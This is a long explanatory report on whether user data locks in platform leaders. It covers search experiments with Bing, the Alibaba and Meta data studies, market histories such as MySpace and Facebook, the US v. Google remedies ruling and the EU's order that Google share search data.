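The payments also measure how attached people are to their search engine. For $1, people did 31% of their searches on Bing during the two weeks, for $10 they did 64%, and for $25 they did 74%. Attachment varies widely among real users, although the worked example used a single number, t, for everyone. Many people hardly care which search engine they use, while roughly a quarter would want more than $25 to give up Google for two weeks. Those who hardly care might switch for a small improvement in quality, but only if they know about it, and most of them have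 little idea how good Bing is now.

### If Microsoft had Google's data

The results so far come directly from the experiment, but Allcott and colleagues had to simulate what would happen if Microsoft received Google's click-and-query data. They fitted a model of how people choose a search engine to the experimental results, then combined it with an estimate of returns to data based on Bing's logs. They describe this last part as more speculative than the rest.

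Researchers followed 43,991 search terms that did not appear in Bing's records from the previous year. Each time the number of searches for a term doubled, the chance that someone would click the top result rose by about the same amount. On this basis, Google's data would raise that chance on Bing from 23.5% to 24.8% on average, or to about 25% if Bing also learned from related queries.

The simulations cover desktop search in the United States, with Google and Bing as the only choices. In the figures below, each search engine's results can improve or worsen as it gains or loses data.

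| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain to each user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | $0 |
| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing becomes the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |
| Users know both search engines, pay attention and can switch at no cost | 75.7% | $5.92 |
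| The same, and Google shares its data | 75.6% | $5.94 |

Data sharing does almost nothing in this simulation, partly because it improves Bing's results so little. Reversing the order of the results cut clicks on the top result by 15 points and lowered Bing's market share by perhaps 3.4 points. At the same rate, a 1.3-point gain in clicks would raise its share by about 0.3 points. Sharing also has little effect because the simulation assumes that people who have never used Bing don't hear that it has improved, which leaves out reviews and word of mouth. But sharing hardly matters even when everyone knows how good both search engines are.

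The simulation also gives a rough idea of how strong the data feedback loop is. If Bing became the default everywhere, Google's share would fall to 50.1% before anyone's results changed. Bing would then have more than four times as many searches to learn from, but the resulting improvement would lower Google's share by only another 0.1 percentage points. In a market close to tipping, that second loss would be large and would lead to further losses.

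The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how users respond to quality. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted their sample to resemble American computer users, the estimate changed sign, as if people slightly preferred the reversed results, which is almost certainly noise. They therefore repeated the simulation with the strongest response that their main estimate allowed. Sharing the data still left Google's share at 88.9%. With well-informed, attentive users, sharing the data lowered Google's share from 75.3% to 74.8%.

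These figures apply to Bing, which already has a great deal of data. The estimate for Google's data assumes Bing would have about 4.3 times as much data as it has now, or roughly two doublings. A newcomer with a thousandth of Google's data would get ten doublings and, on the same curve, a much larger improvement. This is compatible with the Cliqz experiment, where more data still helped with rare queries. But shared data alone would not persuade people to try the newcomer's search engine.

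Requiring people to choose has little effect in the simulation because most Google users would choose Google. Giving Bing every default moves far more people to Bing, but many of them strongly prefer Google and would fail to switch back, which explains the loss of about $73 a year. A two-week trial followed by a choice avoids most of that loss. It would be difficult to organise, but it directly addresses the problem seen in the experiment, that Google's users don't know the alternative.

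### Shopping without personal data

Personal data seems to matter much more for an online shop that recommends products. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Sun, Yuan and colleagues, reports an experiment at Alibaba that removed personal data from the recommendations for about half of 555,800 customers.

The recommendations then concentrated on mainstream products and larger sellers. Harvard Business Review (2024) reports that purchases fell by 81%. That figure probably refers to purchases made through the recommendations, since customers could still search for a product by name.

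USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) reports that large merchants lost little, while small merchants selling niche products lost the most. Without personal data, an algorithm can recommend only what is popular in general, which is of little use to niche sellers. Newer customers, women and people in small cities cut back more than others. The result for newer customers is surprising, because Alibaba should know least about them. Perhaps experienced customers are better at finding things without help.

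A new shopping site has no personal data on its customers, which puts it in much the same position as Alibaba when it ignored customers' data in the experiment. This lack of data could be a serious barrier to entry. But the new site would start collecting data at once, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly it would catch up. A fall in purchases on Alibaba also doesn't show that people went to another shop.

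The result for small merchants adds to Pasquale's account of functional sovereignty. Someone who sells an unusual product has a good reason to stay with a platform that can identify the few customers who might want it, even if she dislikes the platform's rules. Three of the five researchers worked for Alibaba, which has an interest in showing that limits on personal data cause harm.

### Advertising with and without purchase records

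In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2024), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues tested the first step of the revenue loop, from data to more profitable advertising, on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Many shops put a few lines of code on their websites that report purchases to Meta. Meta uses these records to predict who else will buy the product and shows them the advertisement. Without the records, it could still target people likely to click, since it can see clicks on its own sites.

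The experiment ran for one week in autumn 2021 and covered 70,909 advertising campaigns. For each campaign, the researchers targeted likely buyers in one 5% of the audience and likely clickers in another 5%. A random tenth of each 5% saw none of the campaign's advertisements, which showed how many people would have bought the product without seeing them.

When Meta aimed ads at likely buyers, the median campaign paid $38.16 for each extra customer. Aiming at likely clickers instead would raise the cost to $49.93, or 31% more, assuming the median loss of effectiveness. When the researchers looked at purchases again six months later, they found a similar difference, with costs of $112.69 and $154.77 for each extra customer. However, about a tenth of campaigns would have done better by aiming at clickers. Wernerfelt and colleagues think this may be because Meta's usual method sometimes spends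 money on people who were going to buy anyway.

They also conclude that small advertisers suffer more from losing the purchase records, but that depends on how the harm is measured. For every $1,000 they spent, small advertisers lost 17.6 customers and large ones lost 3.8. However, small advertisers' cost per customer rose by 28%, compared with 39% for large advertisers, because their campaigns worked much better to begin with.

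This is good evidence that data makes advertising more valuable, but weaker evidence that it protects the largest platform. The records came from the shops' own websites, and TikTok, Snapchat and Pinterest offer similar code, so a shop can report its sales to several platforms. The experiment also tested how a shop's sales records affect its own campaign. Meta's predictions could still draw on data from other websites in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much one advertiser gains from other advertisers' records. That gain would be the advertising equivalent of across-user learning, and it should give a platform with more advertisers an advantage.

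The researchers also did not measure Meta's revenue. They changed a small part of each campaign while the rest of the market stayed the same. If every advertiser lost these records at once, the price of advertising might fall, or Meta might find other ways to predict who will buy. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but could not block publication over its results.

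The revenue loop would be weaker if advertisements drove users away, but Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, found no sign of this in search. They analysed an experiment in which a search engine made advertisements less prominent for some of 3.3 million American users. Overall, people preferred the version with more prominent advertisements. Newer websites were more likely to advertise, so the advertisements may have shown people useful sites that the search engine did not yet rank highly. Allcott and colleagues found that removing most of Bing's advertisements did not raise its market share. A search engine can apparently earn this money without losing many users, at least at the advertising levels tested.

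### Too short to see a rival improve

No experiment has followed both loops from start to finish. Allcott and colleagues observed people who search but not advertisers. Wernerfelt and colleagues measured advertisers' results, but didn't observe whether Meta spent its revenue on attracting users. Bing also changed little while people tried it. Nobody has given a smaller search engine the leader's data, let it improve for several years, and then counted how many people switched to it.

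The closest substitute is the Chinese experiment with search suggestions. Lei and colleagues point out that if they had ended it after a few weeks, the leader's help would have looked about twice as valuable as it later proved. The one-week experiment at Meta could have the same problem, because advertisers had no time to adapt. For search, a short experiment may instead understate the effect, since people might tolerate bad results for two weeks but not for two years.

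## Leading platforms that fell and leading platforms that lasted

Evans and Schmalensee use market histories to test the claim that network effects protect leaders. These histories cover longer periods than the experiment that paid people to search on Bing for a few weeks, which can't show whether Google will still lead in ten years. Evans and Schmalensee argue that a successful firm's network effects don't prove that nobody will displace it, because the firm may simply be better than its rivals. A proper test looks at whether leaders in markets with network effects keep their lead, and many have not.

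### Leaders that lost

When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, MySpace had far more users and far more data about them. In India, the most popular social network was Google's Orkut, which had millions of users, while Facebook had none. Facebook had 300 million users worldwide by September 2009, and a year later it led in India too.

People stayed on MySpace and Orkut mostly because their friends were there, which is a direct network effect. Facebook overcame this by starting small. It launched for Harvard students in 2004 and then spread to other colleges, where a network of a few thousand people could include most of those a student wanted to reach. Students could also keep a MySpace profile while they tried Facebook, and both were free. Evans and Schmalensee give a similar account of OpenTable, a restaurant booking site that nearly failed while signing up restaurants all over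 the United States and recovered by concentrating on individual cities.

MySpace clearly lost to Facebook despite having a strong network effect, but the market was young. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the antitrust case over Facebook, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that almost 850 million people a month used Facebook by the end of 2011. Many of them had probably never used MySpace. A challenger that can sign up newcomers doesn't have to persuade many people to leave the leader. Facebook now has about 240 million monthly users in the United States, where 250 to 300 million people are over 13, so a new rival would find few newcomers there.

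In 2001 the magazine *Industry Standard* called eBay "unstoppable". Its buyers and sellers attracted each other. By 2016, according to Evans and Schmalensee, eBay's net revenue was only about 7% of Amazon's. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Amazon counts the full price of goods it sells itself as revenue, while eBay counts mainly its fees. Still, Amazon did overtake eBay. It bought goods and shipped them from its own warehouses, so it could offer shoppers a wide choice before many outside sellers joined. Shoppers and sellers could also use Amazon without leaving eBay.

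Google beat search engines that had more data. Manne and Auer, in *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia* (2021), argue that if more data always won, Yahoo and AltaVista should have easily beaten Google after its launch in 1998. Google's home page had little besides a search box, while the older companies' home pages were crowded with categories. Google also ranked pages with PageRank, a method that treats a link from one page to another as a sign of quality. Google could collect those links by copying the web, which takes computers but no users, so AltaVista's records of earlier searches did little to protect it from Google.

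Google's ranking now also relies on 13 months of clicks, which a newcomer can't collect by copying the web. The early history is therefore good evidence that a better idea can beat a larger store of data when the idea uses data anyone can gather, but weaker evidence that somebody could beat Google that way today.

Spotify also changed what data was useful. Evans and Schmalensee point out that when Spotify reached the American market in 2011, Apple already had over 50 million iTunes users and was selling them about 250 million songs a month. Apple knew a great deal about what people bought. But Spotify let people stream songs without buying them, and it could learn from every song they played or skipped.

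### Forecasts of permanent dominance

Manne and Auer collect failed predictions of lasting dominance. In 1995 the writer James Gleick warned in the *New York Times* that Microsoft might soon collect a charge on every airline ticket, credit card purchase and website visit. Others expected Microsoft to extend its power from Windows to the whole internet. But the Microsoft Network, its dial-up service and web portal, never became the main way to get online.

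American and European authorities brought cases against Microsoft, so the law may have helped prevent what Gleick feared. Manne and Auer doubt this because the remedies were fairly weak. They add that if the threat of antitrust action was enough to restrain Microsoft, it should restrain today's firms too. That may be true, but the threat works only if firms believe the authorities will act on it.

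A collection of failed forecasts also leaves out those that came true. In 2009 Pasquale doubted that a Google killer would succeed, and Google's share of American searches grew over the next eleven years. In Europe its share has been above 90% for many years. Evans and Schmalensee cite research that found that the leading online platforms changed frequently, within periods of less than a decade. However, those studies date from 2013 and 2017 and cover an earlier period of the internet.

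ITIF's *Monopoly Myths*, a report from the think tank that published Kennedy's work, describes this kind of competition as a succession of "temporary monopolists", a phrase it takes from the economists Joseph Farrell and Michael Katz. Each firm has most of the market until a new product displaces it. A British review in March 2019 was more pessimistic, describing the largest platforms as "not imminently under threat". The two descriptions are compatible because a temporary monopoly could still last for decades.

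### How Facebook stayed in front

Facebook bought Instagram, a two-year-old photo-sharing app, in 2012. In 2014 it paid about $19 billion for WhatsApp, a five-year-old messaging app. The FTC approved both purchases, but in 2020 it sued Facebook, arguing that the company had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove them as threats.

Facebook would have had less reason to pay so much if network effects had made it safe, so the purchases support Evans and Schmalensee's view that a rival can threaten even a very large network. But they also show that a leader can survive the threat by buying the rival, even if users move to it. About 225 million Americans now use Instagram each month, and when they spend time there instead of on Facebook, the same company still sells the advertisements.

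Meta, the company's name since 2021, also copies its rivals. Snapchat popularised "stories", posts that disappear after 24 hours, and Instagram then added its own version. Manne and Auer consider Snapchat's losses to Instagram evidence of healthy competition and see no sign that better data caused them. They may be right about data, but Instagram could offer the copied feature to people whose friends already used it. Snapchat survived and had 280 million daily users in early 2021.

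The FTC lost its case in November 2025. The court decided only that Meta has no monopoly now. It accepted that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market when Facebook made the purchases, and it didn't decide whether the purchases had harmed competition. In October 2026 the FTC was asking an appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

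### TikTok

TikTok is a difficult case for Pasquale and for his critics. It entered the United States in 2018, and had 93 million monthly users there by September 2020 and more than 170 million by early 2025. It had a head start, because its Chinese owner, ByteDance, already ran a similar app in China and had bought Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app popular with American teenagers, which it merged into TikTok. But Facebook and YouTube still had far more users and data.

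Facebook's most distinctive data showed who knew whom, and the company used to fill people's feeds mainly with their friends' posts. TikTok's main feed, For You, instead uses what a user has watched to predict which video she will want next. People spend more than 70% of their time on the app in this feed. Predicting what a user will like from her own viewing is within-user learning, and when other people's viewing improves the prediction, the algorithm is doing across-user learning too.

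Short videos may also make the learning faster. Someone who watches one-minute videos for an hour decides sixty times whether to keep watching a new video or swipe past it, compared with six times for ten-minute videos. This could help explain how TikTok grew so quickly against YouTube, which also recommended videos by interest and had a much larger collection.

Facebook's network effect still worked where TikTok directly challenged it, in sharing among friends. TikTok asks people to import their contacts, but one of its executives estimated that fewer than 10% do, and users spend only about 1% of their time on its tab for friends' videos. TikTok could grow anyway because friends' posts had become less important. Many people's friend lists were out of date, their conversations had moved to group chats, and faster mobile networks had made video easy to watch. By January 2025, Americans spent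 only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content.

People also didn't have to leave Facebook to try TikTok. Facebook has 240 million American users and TikTok has 170 million. At most 300 million Americans are over 13, so at least roughly 110 million must use both. Video creators often post the same videos on several apps, so a large audience didn't give Facebook or YouTube exclusive use of their work.

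Meta responded with Reels, a short-video feature copied from TikTok, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024, or roughly 2.5% of its $161 billion in advertising revenue. It also gave up some revenue, because Reels carried fewer advertisements than its other features. Few smaller companies could have afforded this. The revenue loop thus helped Meta compete even after its knowledge of people's friendships had lost much of its value.

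TikTok's entry into the market is hard to explain with Pasquale's argument, since the established firms had more users, data and money. But TikTok is also weak evidence that data matters little, because its main attraction is a feed that improves with use. It also has not displaced Meta. Meta's share of the time people spent on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and the much smaller MeWe was 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2025. The two figures come from opposing experts at the trial, so the size of the fall is approximate.

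### What would have happened otherwise

India's government banned TikTok in 2020. To estimate the ban's effect on Meta's apps, John List, an economist working for Meta, compared India with a weighted average of other countries in which use of those apps had followed the same pattern before the ban. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while time on Facebook in the comparison group had not changed. Time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and by about 25% in the comparison group. Instagram introduced Reels in the same year, which may account for some of the difference.

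TikTok had evidently been taking a lot of users' time from Meta's apps. But the ban shows what happens when a strong rival disappears, and nobody can test what would have happened if the companies Facebook bought had stayed independent. Instagram might have overtaken Facebook, sold itself to Google or faded like MySpace.

Writers also choose their cases after they know the outcomes. Suppose there are 20 leading platforms, and each has a 5% chance of losing its lead in any year. After ten years, about eight will have lost it. A writer who described only those eight, or only the twelve that kept their lead, would not have shown whether a data feedback loop made any difference. To find out, the writer would have to check whether platforms with strong loops lose their lead less often than similar platforms with weak ones.

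Evans and Schmalensee say that one counterexample is enough to disprove a theory. One counterexample does disprove the claim that leaders with network effects never fall, but not the weaker claim that they fall less often. Evans and Schmalensee also accept that some markets with network effects could be natural monopolies.

| Leader and challenger | What the leader gained from use | Could people use both? | What helped or hindered the challenger |
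|---|---|---|---|
| MySpace and Facebook | Users' friends | Yes | Dense college networks and many newcomers |
| eBay and Amazon | Buyers and sellers | Yes | Its own stock and warehouses |
| AltaVista and Google | Records of searches | Yes | A ranking method based on links |
| iTunes and Spotify | Records of purchases | Yes | Streaming, which produced new data |
| Facebook and TikTok | Users' friends and data about them | Yes | Recommendations based on viewing |
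| Google and Bing | Clicks on search results | Yes, but few do | A similar service with fewer clicks |

Four of the five successful challengers attracted people in ways that made the leader's data or network less important. Facebook came closest to having to win the leader's users with a similar service and less of the same data, but it could grow by signing up people who had not yet joined any network. Multi-homing helped all five. A handful of cases can't prove a rule, but these suggest that a leader is most vulnerable when a new technology changes what data is useful and people have an obvious reason to try it.

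Bing lacks both advantages. It learns from the same kind of clicks as Google but has fewer of them, and in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many people discovered that they liked it only after being paid to use it. ChatGPT may be a more serious challenger because it answers questions in a different way. Google's long lead is hard to attribute to data alone, since the company also paid to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and a court has found that it broke the law in doing so.

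## What the US search trial established

Pasquale complained that trade secrecy kept outsiders from learning how much of Google's success came from its users. The federal case over web search ended part of that secrecy, because the government could demand Google's internal documents and question its engineers under oath. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with the results. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 2 September, set out what Google must do in response.

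### Clicks at every stage of a search

Google uses its click-and-query data to rank results, and the court found that the data also helps it decide which pages to copy from the web, how often to return to them, and what to keep in its index. Someone looking for a discontinued tap cartridge may get a good answer only because earlier searches led Google to copy the supplier's page. The Cliqz experiment could not measure this benefit because the researchers reduced the company's click data but left its index the same.

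Google employees wrote enthusiastically in internal documents about the value of clicks. According to one document, every search provides "crystal-clear user feedback", and learning from it was perhaps the main way ranking had improved in 15 years. Another reads, "The source of Google's magic is this two-way dialogue with users." These statements support Pasquale better than the one Peter Norvig remark he quoted, because they explain what the data does. But they don't show how much worse the results would be with half the clicks.

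In its 2024 opinion, the court found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and that 13 months of Google's data equalled more than 17 years of Bing's. An economist compared the distinct phrases that people typed into the two search engines during one week and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

The 93% mostly reflects Google's size rather than a separate advantage. The 17-year figure implies that Google gets about sixteen searches for each one on Bing, so if only one person types a certain phrase in a given week, there is about a 94% chance that she uses Google. If nobody types that phrase again, her click helps only with related queries.

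Google's lead is greatest on rare queries, questions about a particular place, and recent events. Someone who types "us open" in June probably wants golf, but in September they probably want tennis, and a search engine with more users will detect the change sooner. According to a Google document, rare queries make up about a third of all searches and 90% of distinct ones. Their share of all searches was much higher on Cliqz, but Klein and colleagues defined rare queries differently there.

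Executives from Bing and DuckDuckGo testified that they struggle with rare queries partly because they get so few of them. Both companies stood to receive Google's data, which gave them a reason to stress its value. But their testimony is consistent with a 2021 Apple study, which found that Google gave more relevant results than Bing at all but one of the places where people can start a search, and that its lead was especially strong on rare queries.

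### Google's engineers and Google's data

Google replied that its quality came from skill and investment, and the court largely agreed. The 2024 opinion credits Google with hiring thousands of skilled engineers, innovating steadily and building the best search engine in the industry. But Mehta still treated data as important, noting that Google used it at every stage and kept storing it despite the expense because it was worth more than it cost. Data can be worth storing, though, without being essential to a competitor.

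The best evidence on Google's side concerns RankEmbed, one of its newer ranking systems. RankEmbed learns from search logs and from scores that human raters give to results. Unlike Navboost's table of past clicks, it can apply what it learns to unfamiliar queries. Google trained it on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models had used, yet it gave better results and helped particularly with rare queries. Better methods can evidently replace a good deal of data, even for rare queries, where Cliqz was short of it. But a small rival may not have even a hundredth as much data as Google used for the earlier models.

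The evidence in the case also included a 2020 study in which Google found that it wouldn't lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. The court treated this as a sign of monopoly power, since a firm with strong competitors would expect to lose customers. But the finding also weakens the case for the data feedback loop. If people stay when results get worse, the extra quality that Google gets from data can't be the main reason they stay. Allcott and colleagues found much the same when they reversed Bing's results and few people left.

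The court relied mainly on testimony for the claim that better results lead to more use. A Google witness said that users returned whenever the company improved quality, and a Microsoft executive said that quality drives retention. John Giannandrea, who had run search at Google before moving to Apple, said people would become suspicious if they knew something existed and couldn't find it. That may well be true of a page that is missing from the results, but it is probably less true of one that is only ranked lower.

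### How payments bought the queries

The contracts brought Google searches without it having to win over each user. It paid Apple, the browser maker Mozilla, phone makers such as Samsung and Motorola, and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue to make Google the default. Phone makers who wanted Google's Play Store also had to install its search engine and Chrome browser. Some contracts paid a higher percentage for exclusivity, and nearly all the phones covered by those contracts were in the best-paid tier. A company that tried Bing on one model could risk losing much more than the revenue from that model.

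About half of all American searches went through defaults that these contracts covered, and another 20% went through copies of Chrome that people had installed themselves. According to the 2024 opinion, Google paid its partners $26.3 billion in 2021, about 18% of its $146 billion in search advertising revenue that year. Clicks from the searches improved Google's results, and the advertising revenue paid for the next contracts.

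Some of that money came from higher prices rather than better predictions. The court found that Google had raised the price of text advertisements, often by 5 to 15% at a time, so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal fluctuations in its auctions. Few advertisers left. The revenue loop therefore depended partly on Google's power over prices, which could persist even if more data no longer improved the advertisements.

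A rival had trouble outbidding Google because it earned less from each search. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of searches would bring Google $10 but a smaller search engine only $6. If Google pays Apple 30% of its revenue, or $3, the smaller company has to give up half of its own to match the offer. This is why witnesses said that Google's partners couldn't afford to go elsewhere.

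Better results alone didn't get rivals the distribution they needed. Microsoft added AI to Bing and believed that it had closed the quality gap with Google, at least on desktop computers. But no new distributor made Bing the default, and the court knew of no gain in Bing's market share. Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine with AI, left the market because it couldn't get enough distribution.

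Pasquale did not mention payments for default positions in any of the seven reasons he gave in 2009. Some of the advantage he attributed to learning from use came from these payments, because they brought in the use that the learning depended on.

### What the judge did and did not condemn

American law allows a firm to have a monopoly if it wins one by offering a better product. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a firm to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out its rivals, and Google broke that law through its exclusive contracts. Google didn't break the law by having more clicks than anyone else, keeping them private, or using them to improve its results.

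Mehta could order Google to share data anyway, because a court may take away the "fruits" of unlawful conduct, meaning the benefits a firm gained from it. He found that the contracts had added directly and significantly to Google's advantage in scale. On this reasoning, a search engine that had grown just as large without such contracts would not have to share its data with rivals. The EU's order that Google share search data rests on Google's status as a gatekeeper, so it doesn't require a finding of this kind.

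In 2016 Daniel Sokol and Roisin Comerford argued against giving antitrust law a larger role in controlling big data, noting that no court had accepted a theory of harm based on data. Mehta has since accepted one, counting the searches that rivals lost, and the data that came with them, among the harms of Google's exclusive contracts. He did not accept the broader theory that collecting a great deal of data or refusing to share it is harmful in itself, so Sokol and Comerford's point still holds for a firm that has data but no exclusive contracts.

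### How much the contracts explain

Google argued that the court had to calculate how much of its scale and revenue came from the illegal contracts before taking any of it away. The court refused, saying no earlier case required such precision. Google relied on the Microsoft litigation, in which a judge had noted that illegal conduct was not the only or even the main reason for Internet Explorer's success. Mehta answered that this remark concerned a much more drastic remedy, and that requiring the calculation would let a monopolist keep its gains by pointing to some lawful reason for its success.

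This makes sense as law, because Google's own conduct had made it hard to know how the market would otherwise have developed. But the court therefore did not have to estimate how many searches Google would have had without the contracts. Half of American searches went through them, but that share does not measure their effect, because many of those people would have chosen Google anyway. When Allcott and colleagues simply asked Google users to choose a default, only 1.2% switched to another search engine.

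Once the government has proved a violation, the judge resolves doubts about the remedy in the government's favour, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December. An order to share data therefore doesn't mean that anybody has shown how much the data will help. The trial provides strong evidence of what Google paid for, how it used clicks and what its employees believed about them. Finding out how far a rival would catch up would require giving it the data and observing the results.

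### What Google has to share, and with whom

Google proposed only to end the exclusive terms, and had already begun to change its contracts. Mehta accepted most of this proposal but thought it was not enough for a market that had been "frozen" for over ten years. He expected Google's partners to keep choosing it even when they were free not to, because of the quality and revenue it had built up. He cited a case about the Play Store in which an appeals court had approved stronger measures for a similar reason. Google's illegal conduct had strengthened the Play Store's network effects, so Google had to open its catalogue of apps to competing stores.

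Google must give "qualified competitors" two kinds of search data at no more than the cost of supplying it. The first is a list of the web addresses in its index, with details such as when it last copied each page. Google has to supply this list only once, so a rival must then keep its own copy of the web up to date. The second is the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, though not the systems themselves. It includes click-and-query data, which a newcomer can't buy elsewhere.

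The order lasts six years. Google had asked for three and the plaintiffs for ten. Many click records will be out of date long before the order ends, so a competitor that received them only once would soon need new ones.

Google doesn't have to share its advertising data, because the court found too little evidence that sharing it would increase competition. However, competitors earn less per search, which makes it hard for them to outbid Google for default placement. The court did order Google to supply competitors with finished search results and text advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own systems. This should help a new search engine answer rare queries from its first day. But it may slow the new engine's learning, as Lei and colleagues suspected happens when a search engine buys its search suggestions from another company.

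The court then had to decide which companies count as qualified competitors. A company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, or against firms in those markets. Google wanted every company to requalify each year, warning that some might otherwise take the data and abandon their plans, or just resell Google's results under another name. The plaintiffs called the yearly requirement red tape. Mehta sided with Google because an audit might uncover abuse only after people's data had leaked. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily.

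A technical committee will help the government and the court enforce the order. In 2013 Pasquale proposed a committee that would investigate complaints from websites, but a website that loses its visitors has no obvious way to use this one. The court also rejected a ban on Google favouring its own services and a plan to give publishers more control over how Google uses their content. The order is designed to help Google's rivals and does little for the businesses whose dependence on platforms Pasquale called functional sovereignty.

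### How chatbots changed the case

No witness at the first trial, in 2023, described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing on remedies did. By then tens of millions of people were using chatbots such as ChatGPT to find information they would once have looked up with a search engine. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and the court thought chatbots were the likely reason. Cue testified for Google, and Apple had billions of dollars in payments at stake, so he had good reason to stress that competition was already arriving.

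Google objected that chatbots were not part of the markets it had monopolised. Mehta replied that they could answer the same broad range of questions as a search engine, so they might become the competitors that search had lacked. He allowed chatbot makers to qualify for the data. He also barred Google from making exclusive deals for its own chatbot, Gemini, so that a phone maker can offer ChatGPT or Perplexity alongside it.

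Chatbot makers may need this data for the same reason small search engines do. A chatbot can look up current web pages before it answers, which is called grounding, but it needs a search engine that can find the right page. OpenAI's Nick Turley estimated that a little more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on rare queries. OpenAI has a stake in this estimate because it could receive Google's data under the order, but the estimate is plausible, since people tend to ask chatbots longer and more specific questions.

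The parties disagreed about what a generative AI product is. The plaintiffs' definition would have covered anything that used the technology, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. The court limited it to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of subjects.

AI also made the judge more cautious about drastic measures. He wrote that AI companies were better placed, financially and technologically, to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. But he also found that AI had not yet changed the balance in the search market, where Google's position looked much as it had at the first trial. He was making a forecast, which he admitted was not a judge's strength.

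### Why Google kept Chrome and may still pay

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell Chrome, and perhaps later its Android operating system. The court rejected this structural remedy, which would have changed what Google owns, and chose behavioural remedies, which restrict what it may do (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, 2025). A court needs clearer proof that illegal conduct caused a monopoly before it breaks up a firm, and this court found that Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints. The ruling doesn't settle whether separating Chrome, which carries a large share of American searches, would have weakened Google's data feedback loop.

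Mehta also refused to stop Google from paying for defaults. He thought a ban would almost certainly cause substantial harm to phone makers, browser developers and consumers, and that some partners might not survive it. Cue's testimony suggests that a ban could also have benefited Google. He said Apple had to pick what was best for its customers, "and today, that is still Google." If Apple kept Google as the default without being paid, Google would save billions of dollars a year and lose few searches.

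Google can still pay partners to make it the default, but it can't require them to keep it as the default for more than a year or stop them from offering a rival's search engine or chatbot. Competitors therefore get a chance to bid every year. Google will still earn more from each search, and so can afford to bid more, unless shared data and bought-in advertisements raise its competitors' revenue.

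The court also declined to make Google show people a screen for choosing a search engine. It found no proof that such screens increase competition, which is consistent with the small effect that Allcott and colleagues estimated.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. The government accepts the finding that Google is a monopolist but wants a stronger remedy. In its July 2026 brief, it asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October the states also asked for a ban on paying for defaults. Without one, they argued, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).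 They object to the revenue loop, which sharing click data would leave largely intact.

Google wants the appeals court to reject the whole case. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in the brief described in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If the judges agree that Google won its defaults with a better product, its rivals will also lose their claim to the data, because Google's scale would no longer be the result of unlawful conduct.

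The two sides are still arguing before the lower court about how to carry out the order. According to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google complained in October that the enforcers were demanding more than Mehta had intended. Both sides want a quick appeal, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. As of 5 December, the appeals court had not ruled.

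## What the EU found when it ordered Google to share search data

The EU's order to share search data is based on the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which sets special duties for large platforms that the EU has designated as gatekeepers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to offer other search engines its "ranking, query, click and view data" on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The gatekeeper must first anonymise any personal data.

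Google has had to comply since 7 March 2024, but for more than two years almost nobody took its data. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act, adopted decision C(2026) 5091. It specifies what Google must share, with whom and at what price. Such decisions are binding but carry no fine, because they don't assess whether a company has complied so far, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), which also covers a parallel decision on Android.

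### Why the Commission wants rivals to have the data

The European Commission argues that a data feedback loop reinforces Google's position, and it fears that the advantage will carry over to chatbots. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, reports from the decision that the Commission considers ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot innovative but thinks Google's chatbots are better at finding material on the web, because Google has so many records of past searches.

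The Commission did not have to measure this advantage, because EU legislators had already decided that gatekeepers must share such data. Its inquiry is therefore better evidence about how to share data than about how strong the loop is.

Search data can also help a rival find pages missing from its copy of the web. Many large sites admit only a few companies' crawlers, the programs that do the copying, but nearly all sites admit Google's because they need to appear in its results. If Google's records show that people looking for a tap cartridge click on a supplier's page that a rival has never copied, the rival can send its crawler there, though the supplier can still block it.

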